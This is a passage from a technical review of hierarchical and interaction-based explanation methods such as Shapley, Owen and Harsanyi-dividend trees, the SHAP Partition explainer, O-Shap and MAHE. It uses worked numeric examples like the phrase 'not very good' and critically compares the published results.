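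Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, reports both kinds of score for single features in models of tabular data. Oh replaces removed features with values from other rows of the dataset and adds a third measure, the effect of the remaining features, which distinguishes cases that have the same interaction value. Take two yes-or-no inputs whose replacement values are on half the time. An OR with both inputs on has an interaction of −0.25, and so does an AND with one input off. The inputs substitute for each other in the OR, while in the AND the input that is off blocks the effect of the one that is on. In Oh's tests, interaction values alone never distinguished substitution from blocking, while labels based on all three measures identified them about three quarters of the time. A tree can help if it shows the scores of both parts next to their interaction, since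 the other input scores 0.25 in the OR and −0.25 in the AND.

### Cancellation

Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel at a node. Suppose a fourth model, the "cancelling model", adds 3 for a and b together, adds 2 for a and c, and subtracts 2 for b and c. The tree again joins a and b first, with a score of 3. Adding c leaves the score at 3, and c scores 0 on its own, so c appears to have no effect. Its removal score and Shapley value are also 0, even though the output is 2 for {a, c} and −2 for {b, c}.

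Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, describe this problem for interaction benefit, the measure behind interaction trees. A group of m words contains 2^m − m − 1 combinations of two or more words, and their positive and negative effects offset each other in the total. The proposed remedy divides the group into separate coalitions twice, once to make the total benefit as high as possible and once to make it as low as possible:

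T = B_max − B_min

For instance, suppose four words, i, j, k and l, have an interaction of 2 within the pairs {i, j} and {k, l}, and −1 within each of the other four pairs. The ordinary benefit is 4 − 4 = 0. The best division, into {i, j} and {k, l}, gives 4, and the worst, such as {i, k} and {j, l}, gives −2, so T is 6. T therefore detects that the words interact, but the absolute interactions add up to 8. Like a tree, T misses some of them because coalitions in a division can't overlap, and no division can hold all four negative pairs at once.

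Oh uses a simpler method to prevent positive and negative values from different replacement rows from cancelling, which is to average the absolute value of a feature's interaction over those rows. This doesn't help when the cancellation happens within a single row, as it does for c when masking has only one replacement value.

### The density of unmodeled interactions

Zhang and colleagues, in their work on interaction trees, define a measure of what each merge leaves out, the *density of unmodeled interactions*. For neighbouring groups a and b, it is

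s(a, b) = ( |B(left neighbour, a)| + |B(b, right neighbour)| ) / ( |B(a, b)| + |B(left neighbour, a)| + |B(b, right neighbour)| + |φ(a)| + |φ(b)| )

The symbols and the denominator are the same as in r, the ratio that decides which groups merge.

The formula for s includes only interactions with neighbouring groups, so s can be low, suggesting that a merge leaves out little, even when it leaves out a large interaction. When "not" joins "very" in "not very good", s is 0.1 / 3.4, or 0.03, because the formula excludes the −3.9 between "not" and "good", the strongest interaction in the phrase. Including its magnitude in both the numerator and the denominator would raise s to 0.55. At the root, s is always 0 because no groups remain outside, even though the root may combine more interactions than any other node.

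Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that s is only approximate, and justify the restriction by saying that distant groups usually interact little. For the first five merges on film reviews from SST-2, they check how often some non-adjacent pair had a higher density than the pair the algorithm merged. The table gives these rates as percentages. They don't measure how much s misses. ELMo is an older language model built from LSTMs, and CNN is a convolutional network.

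| Merge | BERT | ELMo | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 19 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 7 | 14 |

The assumption rarely failed for BERT but failed in up to a fifth of cases for the LSTM. However, the check favours adjacent pairs, because the density of a non-adjacent pair has four interactions with neighbours in its denominator and that of an adjacent pair has only two. If every term in both formulas equalled 1, the adjacent pair would have a density of 0.20 and the non-adjacent pair 0.14. The true failure rates could therefore be higher. Even a low rate would not show that the omitted interactions are small in total, since many weaker pairs can together outweigh the strongest one.

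### When the tree is enough

Singh and colleagues intended a tree as a simple summary, not a display of every group. In one example, an image network labels a photograph of an ice-hockey player "puck". The tree contains one patch around the puck and another around a skate, and the network separates "puck" from the other leading classes only when these patches merge. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network treats skates as evidence for pucks, a bias it learned from its training photographs. A reader can learn this from a single node without knowing which parts of the skate mattered.

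If every set with a non-zero dividend is a group in the tree, the tree's scores exactly determine the output for every masked input. To predict v(S), a reader adds the scores of the single features in S and the interactions at all nodes whose groups lie entirely within S. This rule is exact for the three-way model, whose only non-zero dividends belong to {a, b} and {a, b, c}, but for the b–c model it predicts 0 for {b, c} instead of 2.

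We can use the same rule to compute a tree's R², the measure of fit that Butler and colleagues use for lists of interactions. For "not very good", the natural tree that pairs "very" with "good" reaches only 0.47, because it predicts 1.7 for "not good" when the output is −1.5. The best list of single-word scores reaches 0.58, though it has the advantage of being fitted to the table. Pairing "not" with "good" instead raises the tree's R² to 0.97, so one tree captures nearly all of the interactions in this example even though they are not nested.

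Whether a model's interactions are nested also depends on how the tree scores groups. In the earlier example, any one of "superb", "brilliant" and "excellent" is enough. If the tree scores each group of words by itself, all three pairs interact, and the pairs overlap. If it scores each group by removing it from the input, the output falls only when all three words are gone, so a single three-word interaction describes the model exactly.

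Real models probably break the condition often, since Butler and colleagues found heredity in language models. If three words interact as a group and each pair of them also interacts, a tree can show only one of the pairs.

### Reporting what is left out

A tree could come with a number for how much it omits. Ren and colleagues define such a number for a chosen collection Ω of feature sets:

R_Ω = Σ |w(S)| / ( Σ |w(S)| + |Δ| )

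The sums run over the sets in Ω, and Δ is the model's output minus their dividends. They use this measure for graphs, but one could also use the groups in a tree as Ω. The table compares the measure with R² for the four small models, each of which has a tree that joins a and b first.

| Model | R_Ω | R² |
|---|---|---|
| b–c model | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| a–c model | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| three-way model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
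| cancelling model | 1.00 | 0.63 |

A reader can tell from either R_Ω or R² that the tree omits something in the b–c and a–c models. But for the cancelling model, R_Ω is a perfect 1, because the omitted dividends of 2 and −2 cancel inside Δ. R² squares each error before adding, so the omission still lowers it. Computing R² also doesn't require the dividends, and an investigator can estimate it from a random sample of masked inputs when the full table of v(S) is too large to compute.

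A warning can also apply to a particular feature or group. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares the models x1 + x2 + x3 and x1 + 2·x2·x3. When every input is 1, both models give each feature a Shapley value of 1. The *Shapley residual* measures how far a feature's contribution is from being the same for every set of features it could join. It is zero for every feature in the first model, but not for x2 and x3 in the second. The pair {x2, x3} has a residual of zero in the second model because neither feature interacts with anything outside the pair.

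This is useful for a tree node because it shows whether the group is self-contained. Residuals also remain nonzero under cancellation. In the cancelling model, the residual for c is 0.71 times the size of its effects, compared with 0 for a feature that acts independently. But Kumar and colleagues' definition for groups is weaker than the residual itself because it considers only inputs that contain the whole group. The pair {a, b} in the cancelling model satisfies this definition even though both features interact with c. Computing residuals exactly requires the full table of v(S), so it is feasible only for small inputs.

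### Showing several trees

Different trees can show different groups. For "not very good", one tree can show "very good" and another "not good", which leaves out only the pair "not very". For ten features, nine trees are enough to show all 45 pairs, just as ten teams can all play one another once in nine rounds. Showing every larger group as well would take at least 127 trees, because each tree shows at most eight groups besides the single features and the whole input.

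Zhang, Xie and colleagues give an example of alternative groupings, though not of complete trees. For film reviews that BERT misclassified, they show two ways of dividing the same words into coalitions, one that maximises the coalitions' total effect and one that minimises it. In a favourable review that BERT rated negative, the maximising division contains "humorless horror movie", which supports BERT's mistake, while the minimising one contains a long phrase praising the film's approach to creepiness. Together the divisions show evidence on both sides, but they allow only unbroken spans as coalitions.

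### Letting groups overlap

Another repair is to replace the tree with an *And-Or graph*, as Ren and colleagues do. The graph has single features at the bottom, groups above them and the output at the top. A feature or a small group can belong to several larger groups. Two features that often occur together get their own node, which the larger groups share. An algorithm adds shared nodes where they shorten the graph's total description.

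One test function from Ren and colleagues is x1·x3 + x3·x4·x5 + x4·x6, where each input is 0 or 1. A tree can contain both {x1, x3} and {x4, x6}, but it can't also contain {x3, x4, x5}, which partly overlaps with each of them. The graph can contain all three. On a collection of similar functions, Ren and colleagues recovered all the true groups, whereas the groups with the largest Shapley interaction indices overlapped with the true ones by 0.61 on average (where 1 is a perfect match).

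Ren and colleagues also prove that the dividends reproduce the network's output on every masked input. This is true of any function when the graph includes all 2^n sets, so the result isn't specific to neural networks. The important finding is that most dividends were close to zero, so 10 to 100 groups usually gave a good approximation. The networks were small by present standards, including LSTMs for sentences and ResNets for handwritten digits. Ren and colleagues also adjusted the masking values, within narrow limits, to make more dividends vanish. They describe the method as far from computationally efficient.

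Some later displays draw overlapping groups directly. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) introduces the SI-Graph, in which a link can connect any number of features up to a limit k. The scores on the features and links add up to the model's output. A graph of ten features has up to 55 scores at k = 2 and 175 at k = 3, compared with 19 in a tree. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which uses such graphs to explain how a model's settings affect its performance, mentions that a display can reduce clutter by hiding interactions below a chosen threshold. Such a display, like a tree, omits some interactions, but the reader knows the rule for omitting them.

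Two other methods keep groups separate but handle overlaps differently. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) divides the features into groups, gives each group one score, and also returns a graph of the features' interactions. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), which studies models whose interactions are known from their design, merges any features connected by a chain of overlapping interactions, so that no interaction crosses between groups. In Ren and colleagues' test function, however, the chain connects all five features, leaving a single group with no internal structure.

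Overlapping displays may also be harder to read than trees. *shapiq* (2024), a paper on a software library for computing and plotting Shapley interactions, warns that showing interactions among many features could overload users and lead them to misread the explanation.

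## Using a hierarchy fixed in advance

Some methods take the tree from outside the model. A parser can supply the phrases of a sentence, a segmentation algorithm can supply the regions of a picture, and a long document is already divided into passages, sentences and words. These methods need few runs of the model, or none, to build the tree, because they assume a structure instead of searching for interactions. The tree determines which groups get scores and, less obviously, can change the scores of single features.

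### Parse trees

*LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) uses a constituency parse, which divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller phrases and words. A node can have more than two branches. In one example, the branches are "is", "not" and "heartwarming or entertaining". The method runs the classifier once for each node, keeping the node's words and padding the rest. It then gives every word a score ψ, chosen so that sums of word scores come as close as possible to the measured values:

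minimise Σ [ v(S) − Σ ψ(i) ]²

The outer sum runs over the nodes S of the parse tree, and the inner sum over the words i in each node. The parse of "not very good" has five nodes, and the best-fitting scores for the invented classifier are −1.96 for "not", −0.09 for "very" and 1.71 for "good". They add up to −0.34 although the output is −2, because the fit doesn't have to match the output for the whole phrase exactly.

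The method runs the classifier only on groups in the parse. Chen and Jordan prove that adding a group from outside the parse would not change the scores if the group's value were the sum of its words' scores. The method in effect assumes this value for the groups it leaves out. For "not good", the assumed value is −0.25, but the classifier outputs −1.5.

To measure the interaction at a node, the method sets aside all larger phrases that contain it and fits the word scores twice, with and without the node. The signed interaction score is the total change in the word scores. It is 0.53 for "very good" and −2.77 for "not very good". Subtracting the parts' scores from the group's gives 0.8 and −4.7. The signs agree, but the interaction scores are smaller in magnitude because the fit absorbs only part of each discrepancy.

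Chen and Jordan applied the method to a linear model, a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. The linear model had no interaction at any phrase, as it should. In the BERT classifier for Yelp reviews, the phrase containing "while" had 2.17 times the average interaction in a review where the word meant "whereas", and less than 0.1 times the average in two reviews where it referred to time. The LSTM's ratios were 2.16 for the "whereas" meaning and 1.76 and 0.47 for the time meaning, so it separated the two less clearly. All four models received the same parse, so differences between them can't come from the parser.

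These results don't show that the parser's phrases are the groups that matter to a classifier, because Chen and Jordan did not compare the parse with any other grouping, such as random trees. For reviews with several sentences, they joined the separate parses under one root and left out interactions between sentences.

### The Owen value

Many other methods with a fixed hierarchy use the *Owen value*, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977. Like the Shapley value, it averages what a feature adds to the output, but only over orders in which the members of each group return one after another, with no outsider in between. If there are m groups and feature i belongs to a group of t features, its Owen value is

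Ω(i) = Σ Σ [ |H|! (m − |H| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |S|! (t − |S| − 1)! / t! ] × [ v(H ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(H ∪ S) ]

The first sum runs over every collection H of other groups, where |H| is the number of groups, not features. The second runs over every set S of other features in i's group.

The same restriction can apply at several levels, so that words stay with their sentence and sentences with their passage. For trees that split in two at every node, *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives a recursive formula. If a block T splits into T₁ and T₂, and feature i is in T₁, then

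Ω(i, Q, T) = ½ Ω(i, Q, T₁) + ½ Ω(i, Q ∪ T₂, T₁)

Here Q is the set of features outside T that have already been unmasked, which is empty at the root. The formula gives equal weight to the cases where T₂ is still masked and where it has been unmasked. The recursion ends at feature i, where the value is v(Q ∪ {i}) − v(Q).

Such a tree allows 2^(n−1) of the n! possible orders, or four of the six for three words. Averaging the allowed orders for "not very good" gives different scores for each tree:

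| Tree | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (Shapley value) | −2.42 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| not + (very good) | −2.65 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| (not very) + good | −2.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| (not good) + very | −2.30 | −0.15 | 0.45 |

The classifier and its outputs are the same in every row, but "very" counts as praise in two of the trees and as criticism in the third.

Trees built from Owen values also differ from those in earlier sections because the values inside a group always add up to the group's own value. With the natural tree, for example, "very good" gets 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65. The interaction at every node is therefore zero. The tree shows how the total divides among the branches, but not that "very good" scores 3 by itself or that "not" reverses it.

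### How the tree divides an interaction

We can work out how the tree affects feature scores from the Harsanyi dividends w(T), which split the output into a separate contribution from each set of features T. Shapley and Owen values are both linear, so we can treat each dividend as a small model, score its features, and add up the results. The model for T outputs w(T) when every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. When we restore features one at a time, in any order, the last member of T to be restored receives all of w(T).

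Without a tree, every member of T is equally likely to be last, so each gets w divided by the number of members. The axioms that Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022) list in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* lead to the same result, because they require that features outside T get zero and that T's interchangeable members share w equally.

With a tree, the division of w starts at the smallest group that contains all of T. If k of that group's branches hold members of T, each of the k receives w/k, because each branch returns as a block and each of the k is equally likely to be last. Each branch's share is then divided the same way, level by level, down to single features.

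Every tree puts any two features into different branches at some node, so each feature gets half of their interaction. If a model has only pairwise interactions, its Owen values are therefore the same under every tree and equal to its Shapley values. The tree changes feature scores only through interactions of three or more features.

Take a model that outputs 6 when a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise:

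| Tree | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (Shapley value) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ((a b) c) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| (a (b c)) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The three features have identical roles in this model, so the unequal scores come entirely from the tree. In "not very good", the dividend for all three words is −1.4. "Very" receives a quarter of it (−0.35) when it shares a branch with another word and half of it (−0.70) when it has a branch to itself. Its other contributions add up to 0.55 in every tree, so its score changes from positive (0.20) in the first case to negative (−0.15) in the second.

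The distortion can grow with the size of the interaction. If five features must all be present, the Shapley value gives each a fifth of w. A tree that adds one feature at a time gives them w/2, w/4, w/8, w/16 and w/16, so the largest score is eight times the smallest.

### Masked inputs that never occur

In an example from Rashid and colleagues, a tree over eight features has {1, 2} and {3, 4} in one main branch and {5, 6}, 7 and 8 in the other. The Owen value of feature 1 depends on its effect in only eight settings, in which feature 2, the pair {3, 4} and the block {5, 6, 7, 8} are each either present or masked. A Shapley value would use 128. The eight settings include none where 3 is present and 4 is masked, or where 5 is present and 6 is masked.

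More generally, Owen values never use an input that breaks up two separate groups at once. If one branch holds a and b and the other holds c and d, the calculation skips the four inputs that keep exactly one feature from each pair. Suppose each sentence were a group in the inference problem that mentioned a buffet in both sentences. No run would mask only the two "buffet" words or keep only those two. Each word's score would still include half of their interaction, but the calculation couldn't distinguish it from other interactions between the two sentences.

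Skipping inputs also makes Owen values practical to compute, although the number skipped depends on the shape of the tree. A balanced binary tree over 16 features needs 172 different inputs instead of 65,536. A tree that adds one feature at a time never has two separate groups to break up, so it doesn't allow any inputs to be skipped.

### The Partition explainer

The Partition explainer, added to the SHAP software library in 2020, brought Owen values into common use. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, the explainer halves an image across its longer side, then keeps halving the resulting rectangles the same way until it reaches single pixels or its limit on model runs. Each split takes two model runs, one for each half together with whatever else is visible at that point. If the explainer reaches the limit before splitting a block, it divides the block's value equally among its features.

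For the phrase "not very good" with its natural tree, the procedure first compares the full phrase with the empty input. Splitting the root takes two more runs, one on "not" and one on "very good". After these four runs, "not" has a score of −2.65, while "very" and "good" each have 0.325, half of the 0.65 for "very good". Four further runs separate the two words, giving "very" 0.20 and "good" 0.45.

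Rashid and colleagues say the explainer next splits the block with the largest total value, but their pseudocode orders blocks by a weight that halves with each split. Choosing by total value focuses the runs on important regions, but it can miss a block whose strong positive and negative effects cancel out.

An unfinished calculation therefore gives every pixel in a block the same score, so the heat map shows the shapes of the blocks. Rectangular blocks make it look like a coarse grid. Blocks that followed the outlines of objects would make it look more precise, even if it contained no more information about the model.

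### Fitting the tree to the picture

Rashid and colleagues keep this procedure but replace the rectangles with a *binary partition tree*, a structure originally developed for image and video coding. It starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two touching regions with the lowest distance:

distance = (squared colour range) × area × √perimeter

All three quantities describe the region the merge would create. Patches of even colour merge early, and the area term keeps the tree roughly balanced. The tree depends only on the picture, so it would be the same for any two classifiers.

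The tests covered seven tasks, including photographs, facial attributes and defects in hazelnuts, with networks from ResNet50 to vision transformers. The tests compared the new tree with the rectangular one at equal budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. Two measures tracked how the model's output changed as the top-scored pixels were added or removed. The other two measured how well those pixels overlapped with a labelled region, usually the object. On average across all tasks, the new tree did better at each budget. On ResNet50, however, the rectangular tree was slightly better when pixels were added and worse when they were removed.

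Because the budgets were equal, extra runs of the model can't explain the advantage. But the comparison doesn't separate two effects of a better tree. A tree that follows an object's outline isolates the object faster because it needs fewer splits. A better tree also changes the exact Owen values, which differ between trees when three or more features interact.

One test separates faster convergence from better representation of interactions. Rashid and colleagues replaced the network with an artificial model whose output was the visible fraction of the object, and varied the budget from 100 to 2,000 runs. The rectangular tree needed a much larger budget to match the new tree's scores. The artificial model has no interactions, so both trees would produce identical values if the calculation ran to the end. The whole gain in this test therefore comes from faster convergence. That speed is useful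 because nobody runs the calculation to the end on a full-size photograph, but it is not evidence that the new tree represents interactions better.

In an ablation on 100 images with 100 runs per image, leaving the colour term out of the distance reduced the best overlap with the object by 24 per cent, while leaving out the perimeter reduced it by 4 per cent. Twenty students also ranked four heat maps for each of four pictures. They placed the new method first in 41 of the 80 rankings (51 per cent) and the rectangular version first in 6 per cent. Because the students judged how helpful the maps seemed, their rankings are evidence of plausibility.

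### Conditions on a segmentation

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that Owen values can mislead when the segmentation is poor, and propose conditions for a good one. They first relax two Shapley axioms, so that interchangeable features need equal scores only if they belong to the same group, and only a whole group that never affects the output must score zero. They state that only the Owen value satisfies these rules together with efficiency and linearity.

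As printed, the four conditions do not single out the Owen value. If all features form a single group, dividing the output equally among them satisfies all four, but the Owen value is then the ordinary Shapley value, which usually isn't an equal division. The Owen value gives zero to any individual feature that never changes the output, so relaxing the axiom that requires this does not change how the method treats such a feature.

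Their condition on the tree, the *positive T-property*, is that if the model assigns a segment to a category, it must assign every segment containing it to the same category. For instance, a region showing a dog's face should not belong to a larger region that the model fails to recognise as a dog. Zhou and colleagues point out that rectangles can violate this condition when they add background clutter.

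The condition rules out the reversals that hierarchical explanations were meant to reveal. In "not very good", the classifier scores "good" as favourable and the whole phrase as unfavourable. Every tree has the whole phrase at its root, so no tree can satisfy the condition. It therefore restricts the model's behaviour as much as it restricts the segmentation. The proof that O-Shap's trees satisfy the condition assumes that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores, which is false whenever the parts interact strongly.

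O-Shap builds its tree by finding edges in the picture and using the areas they enclose as the smallest segments. It then merges neighbouring segments when the model gives them similar scores in isolation, so the hierarchy depends partly on the model, unlike a parse or a colour-based tree. But it groups segments that have similar effects rather than segments that change each other's effects.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the saving with 50 features split into two groups, each with five subgroups of five features. They count 2^(2+5+5) = 4,096 evaluations, compared with 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, for exact Shapley values. Counting the distinct masked inputs directly gives 1,024 for one feature's Owen value and 9,724 for all 50 features. All three counts are far below 2^50, but a less balanced hierarchy would save less.

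The table compares methods on ResNet50 and labelled photographs. Higher scores are better for the three measures of agreement with the labelled object.

| Measure | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Share of the scores falling on the object | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Agreement with a box around the object | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
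| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

h-SHAP is an earlier hierarchical method with fixed segments. O-Shap clearly leads on only one of the three measures and comes last of these methods on another. Because the comparison reports time and not the number of runs, it doesn't separate a better hierarchy from a different amount of querying. To test the segmentation itself, Zhou and colleagues show heat maps for six pictures made with different segmentations.

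Agreement with an object's outline is also a poor test of faithfulness when a network relies on the background. A faithful map for the network that used a skate as evidence for "puck" would highlight the skate, which would lower the map's score. Zhou and colleagues list AOPC, which would test the effect on the model's output, among their measures, but their results table does not include it.

### Events and their features

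Some data come with an obvious hierarchy. A *temporal graph* records events that link two items at a particular time, such as a user editing a Wikipedia page. Each event has its own time and list of features. Sussek and Heindorf (2026) explain neural networks that predict future links from past events in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*.

Their Event Explainer gives each event a Shapley value. The Feature Explainer then uses Owen values to divide an event's score among its features, its time and the item at its source. While it varies the parts of one event, it either keeps each other event whole or replaces it with an average event. When computed exactly, the parts' scores add up to the event's score. Shapley values calculated for all the parts of all events at once might not, because they would divide an interaction differently between events with different numbers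 of active parts.

Sussek and Heindorf compared both methods with two earlier ones on four datasets, using several measures of how well a small part of the input preserves the prediction. The average ranks were 1.58 for the Feature Explainer, 2.19 for the Event Explainer, and 2.92 and 3.31 for the earlier methods. But the Feature Explainer took about 50 seconds per event, while the Event Explainer took 1.8 seconds for a complete explanation. The Feature Explainer could also keep one useful feature and discard the rest of the event. Its improvement therefore reflects more computation and smaller units as well as the hierarchy, and the experiment doesn't show how much the hierarchy contributed.

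A case study gives better evidence that the method can find something real about a network. Sussek and Heindorf built an artificial dataset in which a network called TGAT received only the time between events, which was always 1, yet it predicted the absolute time accurately. The Event Explainer gave one event a high score, and the Feature Explainer traced most of that score to the item at the event's source, whose features were all zero. Sussek and Heindorf then inspected the code and found that the network filled gaps with dummy events dated to time zero. When an item had no real earlier events, the network attended to these dummies and could calculate the absolute time from them. They could therefore confirm the explanation from the code, without having to judge whether it looked sensible.

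### Passages, sentences and words

Long prompts also have ready-made levels. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) explains a language model's answers to prompts that contain many passages. It first scores the passages, then the sentences in high-scoring passages, and finally the words in high-scoring sentences. It treats passages that it doesn't split as single units.

Suppose a text has ten passages, each with ten sentences of twenty words. Sampling 100 orders of all 2,000 words takes about 200,000 runs, while sampling 100 orders of the ten passages takes 1,000. If the method then opens two passages, each order contains eight passages and twenty sentences, which adds 2,800 runs. Opening two of those sentences adds another 6,600, for a total of 10,400 instead of about 200,000.

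In tests with two T5 language models and ten documents, ordinary Shapley estimates took 12 to 20 hours per question. Enouen and colleagues reduced this to about an hour or less. Part of the gain came from the hierarchy, and part from *speculative decoding*, which checks in a single step whether the model would repeat an answer it gave to an earlier masked input. Sampling 10 orders instead of 100 cut the larger model's time to five minutes, but this further gain did not come from the tree.

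The selective search can leave an important passage closed if its sentences have opposite effects that cancel. A lower threshold for opening passages reduces this risk but takes more runs.

Enouen and colleagues also used the passage scores to reorder search results. On the Natural Questions dataset, a measure of how early the relevant passages appeared rose from 84.2 to 88.5, though ranking by the network's attention weights reached 88.4. On another dataset, MIRACL, the measure fell from 80.2 to 77.3. Enouen and colleagues attribute the fall to incomplete labels, and with labels extended by a language model, the measure rose from 84.5 to 86.4. These results show how useful the scores for whole passages are, but don't test whether the scores for sentences and words match the model's behaviour.

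### Whose grouping the scores describe

The main defence of a fixed hierarchy is that the analyst can choose it to match the question. A person checking an answer may want to know how much of it came from each document, and then which sentences in that document mattered. The Owen value suits this question because dividing a document into sentences doesn't change the document's total. Suppose a model needs documents A and B to produce an answer worth 6. Scored as two features, each gets 3. If the analyst divides B into two sentences and the model needs both, the Shapley values are 2 for A and 2 for each sentence, so B's total rises to 4. The Owen values are 3 for A and 1.5 for each sentence, which keeps B's total at 3.

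The same numbers also support the objection that the method reports the analyst's grouping as if it were the model's. The model's output depends equally on all three pieces, yet a reader who sees only the final scores of 3, 1.5 and 1.5 would conclude that A matters twice as much as either sentence of B. The scores are correct as a comparison of the two passages, but they are misleading when read as a comparison of the three pieces.

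The defence is therefore strongest when the groups are meaningful before the analysis, as events and documents are, and when the reader can see the tree. It is weak for rectangular halves of a photograph, because the credit assigned to the left half is of no interest in itself. The explainer uses these halves to save computation, and any effect on the exact scores is a side effect. A parse tree has linguistic meaning, but showing that the classifier combines words in the same way requires separate evidence.

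For small inputs, an analyst can measure how much the choice of tree matters by calculating the scores under several trees. In "not very good", the score for "not" stays between −2.65 and −2.30, so "not" lowers the output under every tree. The score for "very" ranges from −0.15 to 0.20, so its sign shouldn't be attributed to the classifier. With exact values, any disagreement between trees shows that there is an interaction of three or more features. Agreement is weaker evidence, because such interactions can offset one another and all the trees share the same masking rule. If the calculation uses sampling or stops early, the analyst also needs to repeat it with more runs, since two trees can disagree only because neither result has converged.

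## Explaining interactions without a tree

An explanation can also list the strongest interactions, each with its own score, without arranging them in a tree. The listed groups may overlap.

The difficulty is choosing which groups to list, because the number of candidates grows quickly with their size.

| Features | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of four | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
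| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 | 15,504 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3.9 million | 75 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 41 billion | 8.3 trillion |

Nesting lets a tree-building algorithm skip most of these groups. Without a tree, a method needs another assumption to limit the search.

### Reading interactions from a small network

Tsang and colleagues limit the search by training a small neural network to imitate the model near one input. Their method, MAHE (model-agnostic hierarchical explanations), has four steps for text:

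1. Change a random selection of features and record the model's output, then repeat. Versions closer to the original input get more weight.
2. Train a small network to predict these outputs, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero.
3. Look for features with strong weights into the same unit of the network's first layer. The network combines features in these units, so features that share one probably interact. Rank the resulting groups by strength.
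4. Fit a formula that adds the strongest interactions to the scores of single features.

The formula in the last step is

predicted output = b + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hₖ(features in interaction k)

Here b is a constant, each g is a function of one feature, and each h is a function of one interacting group. MAHE fits the single-feature part first and then freezes it, so the interactions explain only what that part does not. The display can show R² at every level, so readers can see how much each new interaction improves the fit.

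Training one network takes far less computation than testing every group separately, but the third step relies on the assumption that each first-layer unit captures at most one interaction. If one unit captured both "not good" and "very good", the method could not identify them as two interactions. Tsang and colleagues also warn that the small network can overfit when there are more features than samples, so they recommend using image regions instead of pixels as features.

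MAHE can also check whether an interaction behaves the same way in other inputs. It first checks whether the interaction keeps its sign across a set of examples, then modifies the model's response to the interaction in one example and checks whether the sign reverses in the others. For example, "not" and "bad" might together raise the score in almost every sentence, even those that remain unfavourable overall.

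Archipelago (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) separates detecting feature interactions from scoring them. It combines a detector, ArchDetect, with a scoring rule, ArchAttribute, according to *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (Lu, Ma and Zhang, 2023).

### Interaction indices

Game theory offers several ways to score a group without training a network. They are easiest to compare through the Harsanyi dividends w(T). The Shapley interaction index, which HEDGE uses to choose its cuts, is

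I(S) = Σ w(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1), summed over every set T that contains S

For a single feature, this index is the Shapley value. Two later indices, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, score groups only up to a chosen size. All three indices are linear, treat interchangeable features alike and give zero to any group containing a feature that never affects the output. They differ in how they handle interactions larger than the size limit.

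Shapley–Taylor gives each group below the maximum size its own dividend and divides every larger interaction equally among its subsets of exactly the maximum size. Faith-Shap chooses the scores whose sums best predict v(S), giving more weight to inputs with very few or very many features masked. Under both rules, the scores add up to the model's output, but Shapley interaction index scores do not.

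Take the model that outputs 6 when a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise, and score groups of up to two features:

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all six scores | Predicted output for a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 3 | 15 | 7 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The correct output for a and b is 0. Faith-Shap comes closest but gives every feature a negative score, although no feature ever lowers the output. None of the indices can represent this model correctly with pairs alone, because its only interaction involves three features.

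The difference between the indices also appears in real classifiers. *SPEX* reports an R² of 0.93 for pairwise Faith-Shap scores and 0.72 for Shapley–Taylor scores on film reviews of 8 to 15 words. However, these indices have to score every group of features up to the size limit, and existing software handles only about 20 features.

### Interactions with a direction

An interaction index gives a pair of features one number, even when the two affect each other differently. Suppose a classifier outputs 2 whenever "masterpiece" is present, 1 when only "good" is present, and 0 when neither is. Their interaction is −1. But adding "good" when "masterpiece" is already present changes nothing, while adding "masterpiece" to "good" still raises the output by 1. *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (2023) represents such relationships as a graph with arrows between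 features, which can show which features cancel the influence of others.

Lu, Ma and Zhang propose a related score, the *asymmetric Shapley interaction value* (ASIV). It measures how much the presence of feature j changes the contribution of feature i:

φⱼ(i) = Σ c(S) × { [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] − [v(S∖{j} ∪ {i}) − v(S∖{j})] }

The sum runs over the sets S that contain j but not i, and the weight c(S) depends only on the size of S. As printed, the formula is symmetric, because swapping i and j changes neither the expression in braces, which is their ordinary interaction, nor the weights. For "not" and "good" in the invented classifier, both directions combine −3.2 and −4.6 with the same weights.

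Yet the published scores differ by direction. For "might" and "not" in "you might not buy the ideas", they are 0.044 one way and 0.015 the other. The gap must come from sampling error or from a difference between the code and the formula. An asymmetric score would have to leave out the subtraction and record only what i adds when j is present. For example, when "very" is masked, "good" adds −1.2 if "not" is present, while "not" adds −3.5 if "good" is present.

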